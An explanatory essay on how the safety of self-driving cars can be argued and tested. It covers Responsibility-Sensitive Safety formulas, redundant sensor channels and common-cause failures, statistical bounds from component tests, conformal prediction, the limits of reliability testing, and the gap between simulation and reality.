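Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The braking study seems to contain an example in its contract for the median filter. The formula printed in the appendix takes the larger of the first and second readings and the larger of the second and third, then returns the smaller of those two. The result is not always the median, because the formula never compares the first reading with the third. If the readings are 20, 60 and 20 metres, the median is 20, but the formula gives 60.

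This may be a misprint. But the assurance case also records a Lean proof that the filter satisfies this contract, and a filter that computed the median would not satisfy it. If the formula is printed correctly, the code contains the same mistake and the proof is valid. The rest of the argument might not reveal the problem either, because in covered scenes the formula still gives an accurate distance as long as the second sensor is the radar or the laser. If it is the radar, though, the filter can pass on a reading that is too high because the car ahead is narrow, which is the error it should remove. Keles (2026) warns more generally, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

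The code in the proof may also differ from the code in the vehicle. ScenicProver proves properties of short components written in Scenic, while a manufacturer's controller is more likely to be a large program in another language. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates production cryptography code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Translating control software in the same way would let engineers prove contracts about the program the vehicle runs, though they would still have to trust the translator.

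AI provers do not reduce the testing needed to support the physical premises. To support the assumption about the brakes, a manufacturer would need 688 braking tests without a failure, on a representative mix of roads, loads and tyre wear. No number of tests can support the sensor guarantees as stated, because the study gives them a probability of 100%. If the manufacturers promised 99.9% instead, each would need about 6,900 runs without a failure under the conditions its guarantee covers. Using 99.9% for both sensors would lower the braking bound by less than 0.1 points. Engineers can have an AI write new proofs within minutes if they change the control software, but they have to collect new test data if they change the radar.

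## Self-driving with a proved driving policy and redundant sensors

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies carmakers with cameras, chips and driving software, proposes to test separate sensor systems one at a time so that testing needs less data. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the software into sensing, which works out where everything is, and the driving policy, which decides what the car does. The paper proves that the policy never causes a crash if the sensing is correct, and proposes to test the sensing on recorded drives.

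Their target is one fatal accident in a billion hours, a thousand times better than the one in a million hours they give for human drivers. (The human figure is rough. At 30 miles per hour, Kalra and Paddock's rate for American roads is one death in about three million hours.) At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. By the rule for failure-free tests, a car would have to drive three times that distance without a fatal accident to show that it meets the target.

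### How far behind the next car is safe?

The driving policy follows a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty of care as formulas. This duty requires drivers to take reasonable care, but not to guard against everything other people could do. For example, a driver on a motorway with cars on all sides can't rule out being hit.

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case the rule covers, the front car suddenly brakes at rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react, during which it may still accelerate at rate a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b.

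While reacting, the following car covers vρ + aρ²/2 and speeds up to v + aρ. It needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The front car stops after u²/(2B). The safe distance is the difference:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. We only have to compare where the two cars stop, because the gap is always smallest at the start or at the end. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. This step requires B to be at least as large as b.

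Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. As an example, take a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of b = 4 and B = 8. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the safe distance is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79 metres,

or 2.6 seconds of driving. If the following car can guarantee a braking rate of 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 39 metres. If B has no limit, so that any car ahead might stop dead, the distance rises to 135 metres, and traffic could not flow normally.

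### The proof, and what "never causes a crash" means

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The following car must then make the "proper response". For ρ seconds it may accelerate at no more than a, and then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not move off.

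The proof is by induction, from one safe moment to the next. No crash can happen before the situation becomes dangerous, and at the instant it does, the gap equals the safe distance. The safe-distance formula covers exactly this case, so a car that responds properly either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting the car in front. If it stops, the next safe moment comes when the rules let it move off. The car therefore never hits the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of this result, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

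A car that cuts in can make a gap unsafe in an instant, so RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they have to respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. Each car checks every other road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits never conflict, so the proof only has to consider two vehicles at a time.

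The guarantee that a car "never causes a crash" is weaker than it sounds. RSS holds a driver responsible for a crash only if the driver broke the rules, so a car that always follows them is blameless by definition. RSS does guarantee that no crash can happen if everyone follows the rules, but a car that follows them can still crash if other drivers don't. For example, if the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, a car following at a safe distance may have no time to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible in this case. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can also blame a driver for breaking the rules even when doing so helped other road users.

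For a self-driving car among human drivers, the argument assumes that:

- Vehicles in front never brake harder than B and never reverse into the car behind.
- Hidden vehicles and pedestrians move within set speed limits, and other drivers keep a safe distance from things that only they can see.
- The car itself reacts within ρ seconds and can always brake at b.
- The sensing reports every relevant road user, with the right position, speed and lane.

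A broken assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose that in the example above, the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, and so stops 11 metres earlier than the formula allows for. If the following car holds its speed while reacting and then brakes at 6, it still stops 34 metres clear. A loss of grip by the following car is more serious, because a car that can brake at only 3 instead of 4 needs another 40 metres to stop. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that rain and snow lengthen braking distances, and that a car that does not detect the vehicle ahead is not guaranteed to obey even the first rule.

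### Errors that matter to the driving policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a sensing error as safety-critical only if it changes whether the situation appears dangerous. The error is a missed danger if a dangerous situation appears safe, and a ghost if a safe situation appears dangerous. Ghosts matter because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

An error's size in metres is a poor measure of how much it matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car has to start slowing at 3 metres per second squared. If it is 5 metres to the side, the car can drive on. An error of 5 metres, which is 3.3% of the distance, therefore determines whether the car brakes.

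Mobileye's safety methodology page now defines a perception error more narrowly, as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This definition is closer to what the public cares about but harder to test. A recording of someone else's drive shows whether the sensing system missed a vehicle, but not whether the self-driving car would have detected it in time to stop.

### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

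The design in the 2017 paper has three sensor systems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of them report it as safe, so it overlooks a danger only if at least two systems do. Suppose each system has a probability p of overlooking a danger in a given hour, and the failures are independent. Each pair fails together with probability p², and there are three pairs, so the car overlooks a danger with probability at most 3p². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6p².

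To keep this total below one in a billion, p must be below 0.000013, or one failure of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data are enough instead of a billion. By the rule for failure-free tests, confirming each rate takes about 230,000 hours, and confirming all six at once with 95% confidence takes about 370,000. This is more than the paper's round figure, but a direct test would take three billion hours, about 8,000 times as long.

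The recordings can come from human drivers, so engineers don't have to repeat the sensing tests whenever they change the driving policy. The paper acknowledges that a car's own driving affects what its sensors detect, but treats the effect as minor.

The formula also depends on how close in time two failures must be to count as joint. It multiplies hourly probabilities, so it counts any two failures in the same hour, even if they are 50 minutes apart. Counting by the minute would make the joint rate 60 times lower, so the hourly figure is cautious for short, independent failures. It can still be too low when there is fog, which can make two systems fail in the same minute.

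### How a shared cause dominates

Mobileye's later design has two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a page on the design, says that a channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges all its sensors. If a channel ran for 30,000 hours without a failure, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 hours.

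The table shows how often two such channels fail together if they share some of their failures. The joint rate is the shared rate plus the product of the two channels' independent failure rates.

| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Hours between joint failures | Joint failures due to the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 0% |
| 0.01% | 50 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9 million | 91% |
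| 1% | 1 million | 99% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99.9% |

If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the combined system fails a hundred times as often as a calculation that assumes independence predicts. Better sensors don't close this gap. If both channels become ten times as reliable and 1% of failures still have a common cause, joint failures become only ten times rarer, while the calculation predicts a hundredfold improvement.

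Fog can make the two channels fail together much more often, even if it never makes both fail for the same reason. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time and accounts for half of each channel's failures. In fog, each channel fails once in 200 hours. Even if their failures in fog are independent, the two channels fail together about once in 4 million hours, 25 times as often as we would predict by multiplying their overall failure rates.

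The 2017 paper allows for some dependence by assuming that the joint probability is at most c times the product of the separate ones, for some constant c. In the 1% row of the table, c would have to be about 100. With channels ten times as reliable, it would have to be about 1,000. A value of c that engineers have established for one generation of sensors may therefore not hold for the next.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated …*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated that directly showing that a car's vision is much safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. The figure falls to 52 million with two independent systems, but rises to 37 billion if their failures have a correlation of just 0.01.

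They also found that showing the correlation to be low enough for the full saving takes about as much data as testing the whole system. This is because showing that two systems almost never fail together amounts to showing that the combined system almost never fails. Weaker claims need less data, but still a lot. To show that fewer than 1% of a channel's failures are shared, testers need about 300 failures of that channel, none of them shared. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours of driving. Testers could collect failures faster by driving in conditions such as fog and low sun, but this only works for causes of failure they have thought of.

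### Do cameras, radars and lidars fail together?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between failures of pairs of image-recognition networks. On handwritten letters and small photographs, it was between 0.57 and 0.74. Training the two networks on different images reduced it, but changing their architecture made hardly any difference. Giving the networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but not enough to give the savings of independent systems. These networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so the results provide little evidence about failures that happen once in 10,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results don't apply directly to cameras, radars and lidars.

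*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies the faults of these three sensors. It considers it reasonable to assume that the sensors fail independently in some conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera but not a radar. However, software faults can freeze or delay the data before the car compares its sensors, and calibration faults can shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor seems to work normally. These claims are based on how the faults arise, not on measurements of how often they occur. Separate channels protect against some of these faults, but not against a fault in something both channels use, such as a clock or a power supply.

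A system can also have less redundancy than its number of sensors suggests. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, because each type of sensor captures only part of the information. For example, radar and lidar can't see the colour of a traffic light, so they can't back up a camera that mistakes red for green.

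Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection about fog. They accept that fog affects both cameras and lidars, but argue that it causes different errors. The camera overlooks objects, while the lidar reports ghosts because its light reflects off droplets. Since they count missed dangers and ghosts separately, the two sensors would rarely make the same kind of error together. They add that in heavy fog, the ghosts would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. This is plausible for ghosts, but fog also weakens the light that returns from real objects, so a lidar can overlook the same car as the camera. The paper gives no measurements of how often this happens.

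MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a copy of a 2018 Ars Technica article, quotes two critics. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but said someone would have to demonstrate independence in practice. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid pointed out that the software combining the sensor systems can have its own faults.

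Mobileye built the channels separately. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two test fleets, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time. The fleets can show that each channel works without the other. But a car that runs only one channel can't show how often both would fail at the same moment, and a single cause can make both fail.

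With only two channels, the car also can't take a majority vote. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses a danger only if both channels miss it, but it also brakes for a ghost in either one. If each channel reports a ghost once in 10,000 hours, the car brakes for nothing once in 5,000 hours. Mobileye now addresses this with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, so that at least two of them must fail for the whole system to fail, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a talk Shashua gave in 2025. The safety of this arrangement still depends on how often two fail together.

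Waymo combines its different types of sensors, whereas Mobileye keeps them in separate channels. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, from August 2026, quotes Waymo's chief executive, Dolgov, as saying that the different types are "not backups to each other" and that combining them gives a far better view than any one alone. A combined system may well make fewer mistakes, but engineers have to test it as a whole. Mobileye's channels are easier to test because each one works without the other.

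### RSS in standards and research

RSS assumes limits on what other road users will do, and the engineering association IEEE has published a standard for such assumptions. IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the foreseeable behaviours that developers must at least consider in safety models such as RSS (IEEE, 2022). A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on applying the standard, including how to find and validate suitable values for the limits (IEEE, 2025). Recorded traffic could supply these values, for example by showing how often drivers brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. A status report by IEEE (2026) announced an amendment that adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The group working on it has eight active voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye.

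IEEE 2846 covers only the driving policy. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that perception errors are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A carmaker could therefore comply with it without any evidence that its sensors fail independently.

Researchers still use RSS as a measure of safety. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run outside the car, and *ScenePilot* (2026) uses it to generate difficult test scenarios. *ScenePilot* calls the safe distances intentionally conservative and replaces them with shorter ones based on physical limits, because the original rules would class many avoidable situations as unsafe. *The Safety Shell* (2023) used simulations to compare ways of coping with faulty driving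 functions. In these simulations, RSS interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, and the RSS system couldn't keep the car in operation in any test where an object stayed in front of it.

Mobileye has changed how it describes its safety target. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the time between failures to be at least as long as in statistics on human drivers. They also require the company to eliminate unreasonable risks and to say openly which risks it considers unreasonable. Mobileye's page on true redundancy still calls for cars several orders of magnitude safer than human drivers.

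How much dependence between the channels is acceptable depends on the target. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and every joint failure is fatal. The 2017 paper gives a rate of one fatal accident in a million hours for human drivers. The channels could share just under 1% of their failures and still match that rate. They could not reach one in a billion hours even if they shared none, because independent failures would still coincide ten times too often.

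## What component tests say about whole runs

Mobileye's targets are failure rates per hour, but most of the component tests in the earlier cases measure a miss rate per image. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 an hour, so even rare misses can add up. To turn a miss rate into a claim about a whole run, engineers need to know how often the running system meets each situation and whether its misses tend to cluster.

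### A bound for a whole run

A situation here means everything that affects the component's output at one moment, including the true state, the light and the road markings. Let e be the miss rate under the test distribution, and let a run last T steps. Suppose that, averaged over its runs, the system meets no situation more than k times as often as the tests did. Then the chance of at least one miss in a run is at most

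kTe.

The rate e is an average of the miss rates in individual situations, weighted by how often the tests sampled each one. In operation, the miss rate in each situation stays the same, but its weight can grow by up to a factor of k. The average miss rate in operation is therefore at most ke per step, and a run of T steps contains at most kTe misses on average. The chance of at least one miss is also at most kTe, because every run with a miss adds at least one to the count.

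The system proof shows that a run without a miss is safe, so kTe also bounds the chance of an unsafe run. The proof also shows that the system stays inside its invariant until the first miss, so k only has to cover situations inside the invariant.

If half the test images show daylight and half show dawn, k is at least 2 for a car that drives only at dawn. The lane-keeping tests spread their images evenly over 160 cells of distance and heading. If a car spends 80% of its time in the four cells around the lane centre, which received 2.5% of the images, k is at least 32. If the car drives in snow and the tests included none, no finite k exists.

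### Why engineers rarely know k

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of actions, uses nearly the same quantity. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio of how often a policy visits a combination of state and action to how often that combination appears in the data. The coefficient is at least 1, and is close to 1 only if the data resemble the policy's behaviour.

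A vehicle's perception component affects the inputs it later receives. A biased lane detector, for example, makes the car drive off centre, which changes the images the detector receives. A new controller also changes them, and *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) warns that this happens even when engineers build the new controller from data collected with the old one. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calls the problem "closed-loop distribution shift". In its example, engineers calibrate a robot's obstacle detector on recorded data. The calibrated detector sends the robot along different routes, so the statistics from the recordings no longer apply.

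The controller has to look more than one step ahead to avoid unfamiliar situations. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) points out that an action well represented in the data can lead to a state from which every available action is poorly represented. For example, a car might enter a bend at a speed common in the data and then be able to leave it only by a manoeuvre that nobody recorded.

Sampling the cells uniformly limits part of k. With 160 cells, even a car that never left one cell would visit it only 160 times as often as the tests did. This limit doesn't cover differences in position within a cell or in the weather.

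### Misses that come together

Suppose e is 0.001, a run lasts 1,000 steps and the tests match operation exactly, so k is 1. A run then contains one miss on average, and the bound is 100%, which is no information at all. The actual chance depends on how the misses fall:

| Pattern of misses | Chance of at least one miss in a run |
|---|---|
| Every step of an affected run | 0.1% |
| Bursts of 100 | about 1% |
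| Bursts of 10 | about 10% |
| Independent | 63% |
| Exactly one in every run | 100% |

All five patterns have the same miss rate per image, so testing separate images can't distinguish them. The last pattern shows that no smaller bound would be correct if engineers know only k, T and e. To justify the 63%, they would need evidence from consecutive images that misses are independent, as in the taxiing case.

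Error patterns that affect fewer runs aren't necessarily safer. A car can often recover from one wrong reading, but it will probably leave the road if its lane detector is wrong 1,000 times in a row.

### How many samples a useful bound takes

For a run of 1,000 steps with k equal to 1, the miss rate has to be below 1 in 100,000 to bring the bound down to 1%. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes 300,000 images without a miss. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion images. The table compares this with other ways of reaching 1% at 95% confidence.

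| Test | Images, with no misses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, k = 1 | 300,000 | Operation matches the tests |
| Separate images, k = 10 | 3 million | k is at most 10 |
| 160 cells, each with its own bound | 48 million | Operation matches the tests within each cell |
| 300 whole runs | 300,000 | Same controller and conditions as in operation |

Testing whole runs takes no more images than the most favourable test on separate images, and neither k nor the pattern of misses matters. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses whole runs because runs with separately drawn starts and disturbances are independent, even though the steps within each run are not. However, engineers have to repeat the runs whenever they change the controller, whereas results for separate images or cells can carry over if the engineers can justify the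 condition in the table.

None of these tests can succeed if the component misses too often. In a lane-keeping cell with a precision of 90%, the bound reaches 100% after ten steps, or one second of driving. Even if all 300 images in a cell had been hits, they would only establish that the miss rate is at most about 1%, and the bound would still reach 100% after ten seconds.

Importance sampling makes better use of a limited number of tests when engineers know where the component is weak. As in stratified sampling, they test those situations more often and weight the results. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains glare, and a detector misses 10% of those. Among 10,000 random images, about ten contain glare, and the detector misses about one of them. If engineers choose 5,000 images with glare and 5,000 without, they get about 500 misses and can estimate the miss rate in glare to within about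 8% of its value.

Glare then contributes 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate. But testing 5,000 other images without a miss only shows that their miss rate is below 0.06%, six times as much. Importance sampling therefore measures a known weakness precisely but can't rule out an unknown one. It also requires knowing the ratio between how often each situation occurs in operation and how often it occurs in the tests. If engineers knew this ratio for every situation, they could calculate the miss rate in operation directly and wouldn't need k.

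### When a miss does no harm

The bound counts every run with a miss, but many of these runs end safely. An output that the abstraction excludes may still be harmless, like many estimates near the lane centre on the precision maps. Or it may push the system the wrong way for one step before the controller corrects it.

The one-dimensional car shows how a proof can take this into account. In the worst case, its next offset is half the sum of its present offset and the perception error. Suppose the car must stay within 1 metre of the centre, the abstraction allows errors of up to 0.2 metres, and misses are never off by more than 1.4 metres. If the car is within 0.6 metres of the centre, one miss can take it no further than (0.6 + 1.4)/2 = 1 metre away. If the next estimate is a hit, the car returns to within (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 metres.

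Any number of isolated misses is therefore harmless, but two in a row can take the car to 1.2 metres. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.001, only about 0.1% of runs with 1,000 steps contain two in a row, compared with the 63% that contain at least one miss. If misses come in bursts of ten, about 10% of runs contain a burst, and every burst is dangerous. Engineers who want to rely on the car's tolerance of isolated misses should measure the rate of double misses directly, and they need evidence for the 1.4-metre limit.

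### Testing many cells at once

Separate bounds for each cell remove most of the dependence on k, but only if all the bounds are right. On the finest lane-keeping map, each of the 160 cells has its own bound, with a margin of 0.062 and 90% confidence. At that confidence, one bound in ten can be wrong, or about 16 on the whole map, and nobody can tell which. A wrong bound is always too optimistic, so an engineer who picks the best-looking cells is more likely to pick ones whose bounds are wrong.

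The actual number is probably lower, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Even in a cell with a true precision of 50%, where the number of hits varies most, the bound fails for only about 1.6% of samples, which would give two or three wrong bounds on the map. The exact binomial bound is much tighter, so it could give close to 16 wrong bounds.

To make all 160 bounds hold together with 90% confidence, testers can divide the permitted 10% among the cells, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for their distance bins. The margin becomes

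√(ln 1,600 / 600) = 0.111.

In a cell with 95% hits, the established precision falls from 88.8% to 83.9%. Keeping the margin at 0.062 would take about 960 images per cell instead of 300.

The correction is unnecessary if no cell has any misses. A single cell with a miss rate above 3/n would produce at least one miss in 95% of tests, so a map without misses establishes the limit for all its cells at once. This is why 300,000 images per cell are enough in the earlier table.

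### An abstraction fitted to its own test data

Testers can also get an overly optimistic result if they choose the abstraction after seeing the test data. The drone formation's error bound is an extreme case because it is built from the largest sampled errors, so no error in that sample can exceed it.

A milder form is to try several abstractions on the same images. Suppose an engineer tries 100 abstractions, each with a true miss rate of 2%, on 300 images. Any one abstraction has a 0.2% chance of showing no misses, but if their results are independent, there is a 21% chance that at least one does. The engineer would then claim a miss rate below 1% for that abstraction.

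The usual remedy is to test the chosen abstraction on new data, as Hsieh does for the lane-keeping model. Without new data, the engineer has to allow for every abstraction that was considered. With 100 of them, it takes about 760 images without a miss, instead of 300, to establish a miss rate below 1%.

### Sizing an abstraction by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses data to set the size of an abstraction and gives a guarantee that allows for this choice. The basic version has three steps:

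1. Measure the component's error in n situations that played no part in training it.
2. Sort the errors by size.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

For 95% coverage with 99 errors, the bound is the 95th smallest error. A new error from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest and exceeding the bound. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Errors on successive images from one run usually aren't exchangeable. With fewer than 19 errors, no finite bound has 95% coverage.

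The 95% is an average over calibration samples, so an unlucky sample gives a bound that is too small. When each sample has 99 errors, one sample in 20 gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new errors.

Coverage is also an average over situations. If 90% of images show daylight and 10% show dusk, a bound that covers every daylight error and half the dusk errors has 95% coverage. For a car that drives only at dusk, the bound would miss half the errors. Separate bounds for daylight and dusk would fix this, but data can't give a separate guarantee for every exact state, because most states never occur twice.

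A guarantee for each time step is also weaker than a guarantee for a whole run. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the errors of a learned motion model. The resulting bound on how far the system strays from its planned path holds with the chosen probability at each step, provided that the calibration errors are exchangeable with those in the real world. At 95% per step, such a guarantee allows an average of 50 violations in 1,000 steps.

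To cover a 90-step run with 95% probability, one can allow each step a 90th of the permitted 5%. This takes at least 1,799 recorded runs, because smaller samples give no finite bound at that level. One can instead score each run by its largest error. Then 19 runs are enough, but the same bound applies at every step, so it has to be wide enough for the worst one.

### Bounds that depend on the state

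Waite and colleagues tested their regional error bounds on Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second controls the car using this estimate and the true velocity. The researchers gave the first network blurred images, which it had not been trained on, and its errors varied greatly with the car's position.

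They recorded 4,000 runs with the controller they wanted to verify, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. Each region gets an equal part of the permitted 5%. With seven regions, this split requires at least 139 runs to set the bounds, however long the runs are.

A verification tool then computed every position the car could reach if all errors stayed within their bounds. The table shows the greatest width of this set at any step. The track is 1.8 units long.

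| Error bounds | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| One for all positions | 0.939 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |
| One for each time step (earlier method) | 0.225 |

The optimised regions halve the width compared with the earlier method, but the computation takes five times as long, because the set of possible positions often overlaps several regions and the tool has to follow each case separately.

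*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the follow-up study, gave the earlier method more data for tuning. That method's greatest width fell to 0.177, so the regions' advantage shrank from about a half to about a third. The computation took 256 hours with seven regions and 48 hours with the earlier method. The bounds covered 95.2% of test runs with seven regions and 94.2% with the earlier method, both close enough to 95% for chance to explain the difference.

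The follow-up also covers a small racing car that uses a laser scanner to drive round a corner, but the gain is slight. With nine regions, the car provably stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with at most 19.99 centimetres for the earlier method. The regional bounds covered 97.5% of test runs, more than required, probably because adding up the nine regions' failure probabilities overestimates the overall probability of failure. Verification took 212 hours, but merging similar cases more aggressively cut this to 109 hours without reducing the guaranteed distance from the walls.

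Counting crashes in the recorded runs could give a stronger guarantee. If none of the 2,000 test runs hit a wall, the failure rate would be below 0.15% with 95% confidence, whereas the conformal guarantee allows 5%. The computation is still useful because it covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, so it shows how close to a wall the car could come.

Both approaches need runs with the controller under test. Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from other controllers to future work, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) considers controllers that are updated repeatedly. *Perceive With Confidence* avoids this requirement by scoring each environment by the detector's worst result from any position in it. The guarantee then holds for a new environment of the same kind, whatever route the robot takes. The drawback is that one bad viewpoint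 can determine an environment's score, even if no sensible route goes there.

### How low a failure rate can tests demonstrate?

Very low failure rates were hard to demonstrate long before neural networks. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered aircraft software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait over a million years for one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

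At ten inputs per second, a flight has 360,000 inputs, and the permitted failure probability per input is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The bound kTe gives the same figure for a component when k is 1, and establishing it would take about 10¹⁵ samples without a miss. Dividing a system into components therefore doesn't avoid the limit if every miss counts as a failure, so the proof also has to show that the system survives most misses.

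Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But flight control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so the same tests would save no time. Checking whether each output is correct can also take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after t hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of surviving another s hours is

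t / (t + s).

A system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To have a 99% chance of running the next 1,000 hours without failure, it must already have run for 99,000 hours without one.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system from the start can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini found few such reasons. Even if a development method has met its target in all of its last ten projects, an observer who knows nothing else should give it only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it in the next. Littlewood and Strigini still considered the aviation requirement of one failure in a billion hours reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

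*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and knows nothing about how often it would fail if it had any. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next test fails is at most about 1 in 25,000. Without the initial belief, it would be about 1 in 1,000.

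Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Their method also suits some components better than others. A proof can justify a strong belief that a short control program has no faults, but a neural network that has already missed some of its test images is known to have them.

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 falls between these views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

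In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the message of their first paper, published nearly two decades earlier, but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to it. How much testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was becoming less of an obstacle. The remaining doubt was increasingly about whether the simulated conditions were right and whether the test could detect a wrong answer.

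## What simulation says about the real world

A simulator can produce a million road images overnight, but they only show how often a detector misses in the simulator. Engineers call the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that an experiment can combine simulated and real parts. For example, a real car can drive on simulated images. Such mixtures help show which part of a simulation is wrong.

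### Where simulation and reality differ

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, and a digital copy of the car and its track. They ran hundreds of matched tests in four ways:

| Test | Motion | Sensor input |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
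| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

In the two mixed tests, motion-capture cameras tracked the real car 100 times a second, and the simulator moved the digital car to match. If the car's behavior differs between the first two tests, the simulated motion is responsible. If a real car behaves differently when given simulated images than it does in the real world, the simulated images are responsible.

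Differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did, and only mixed reality reproduced the real failures. This suggests that engineers with a limited budget for real tests should test perception first. But the car drove indoors, on tracks no more than 6 metres across, and motion may matter more for a full-sized car on a wet road.

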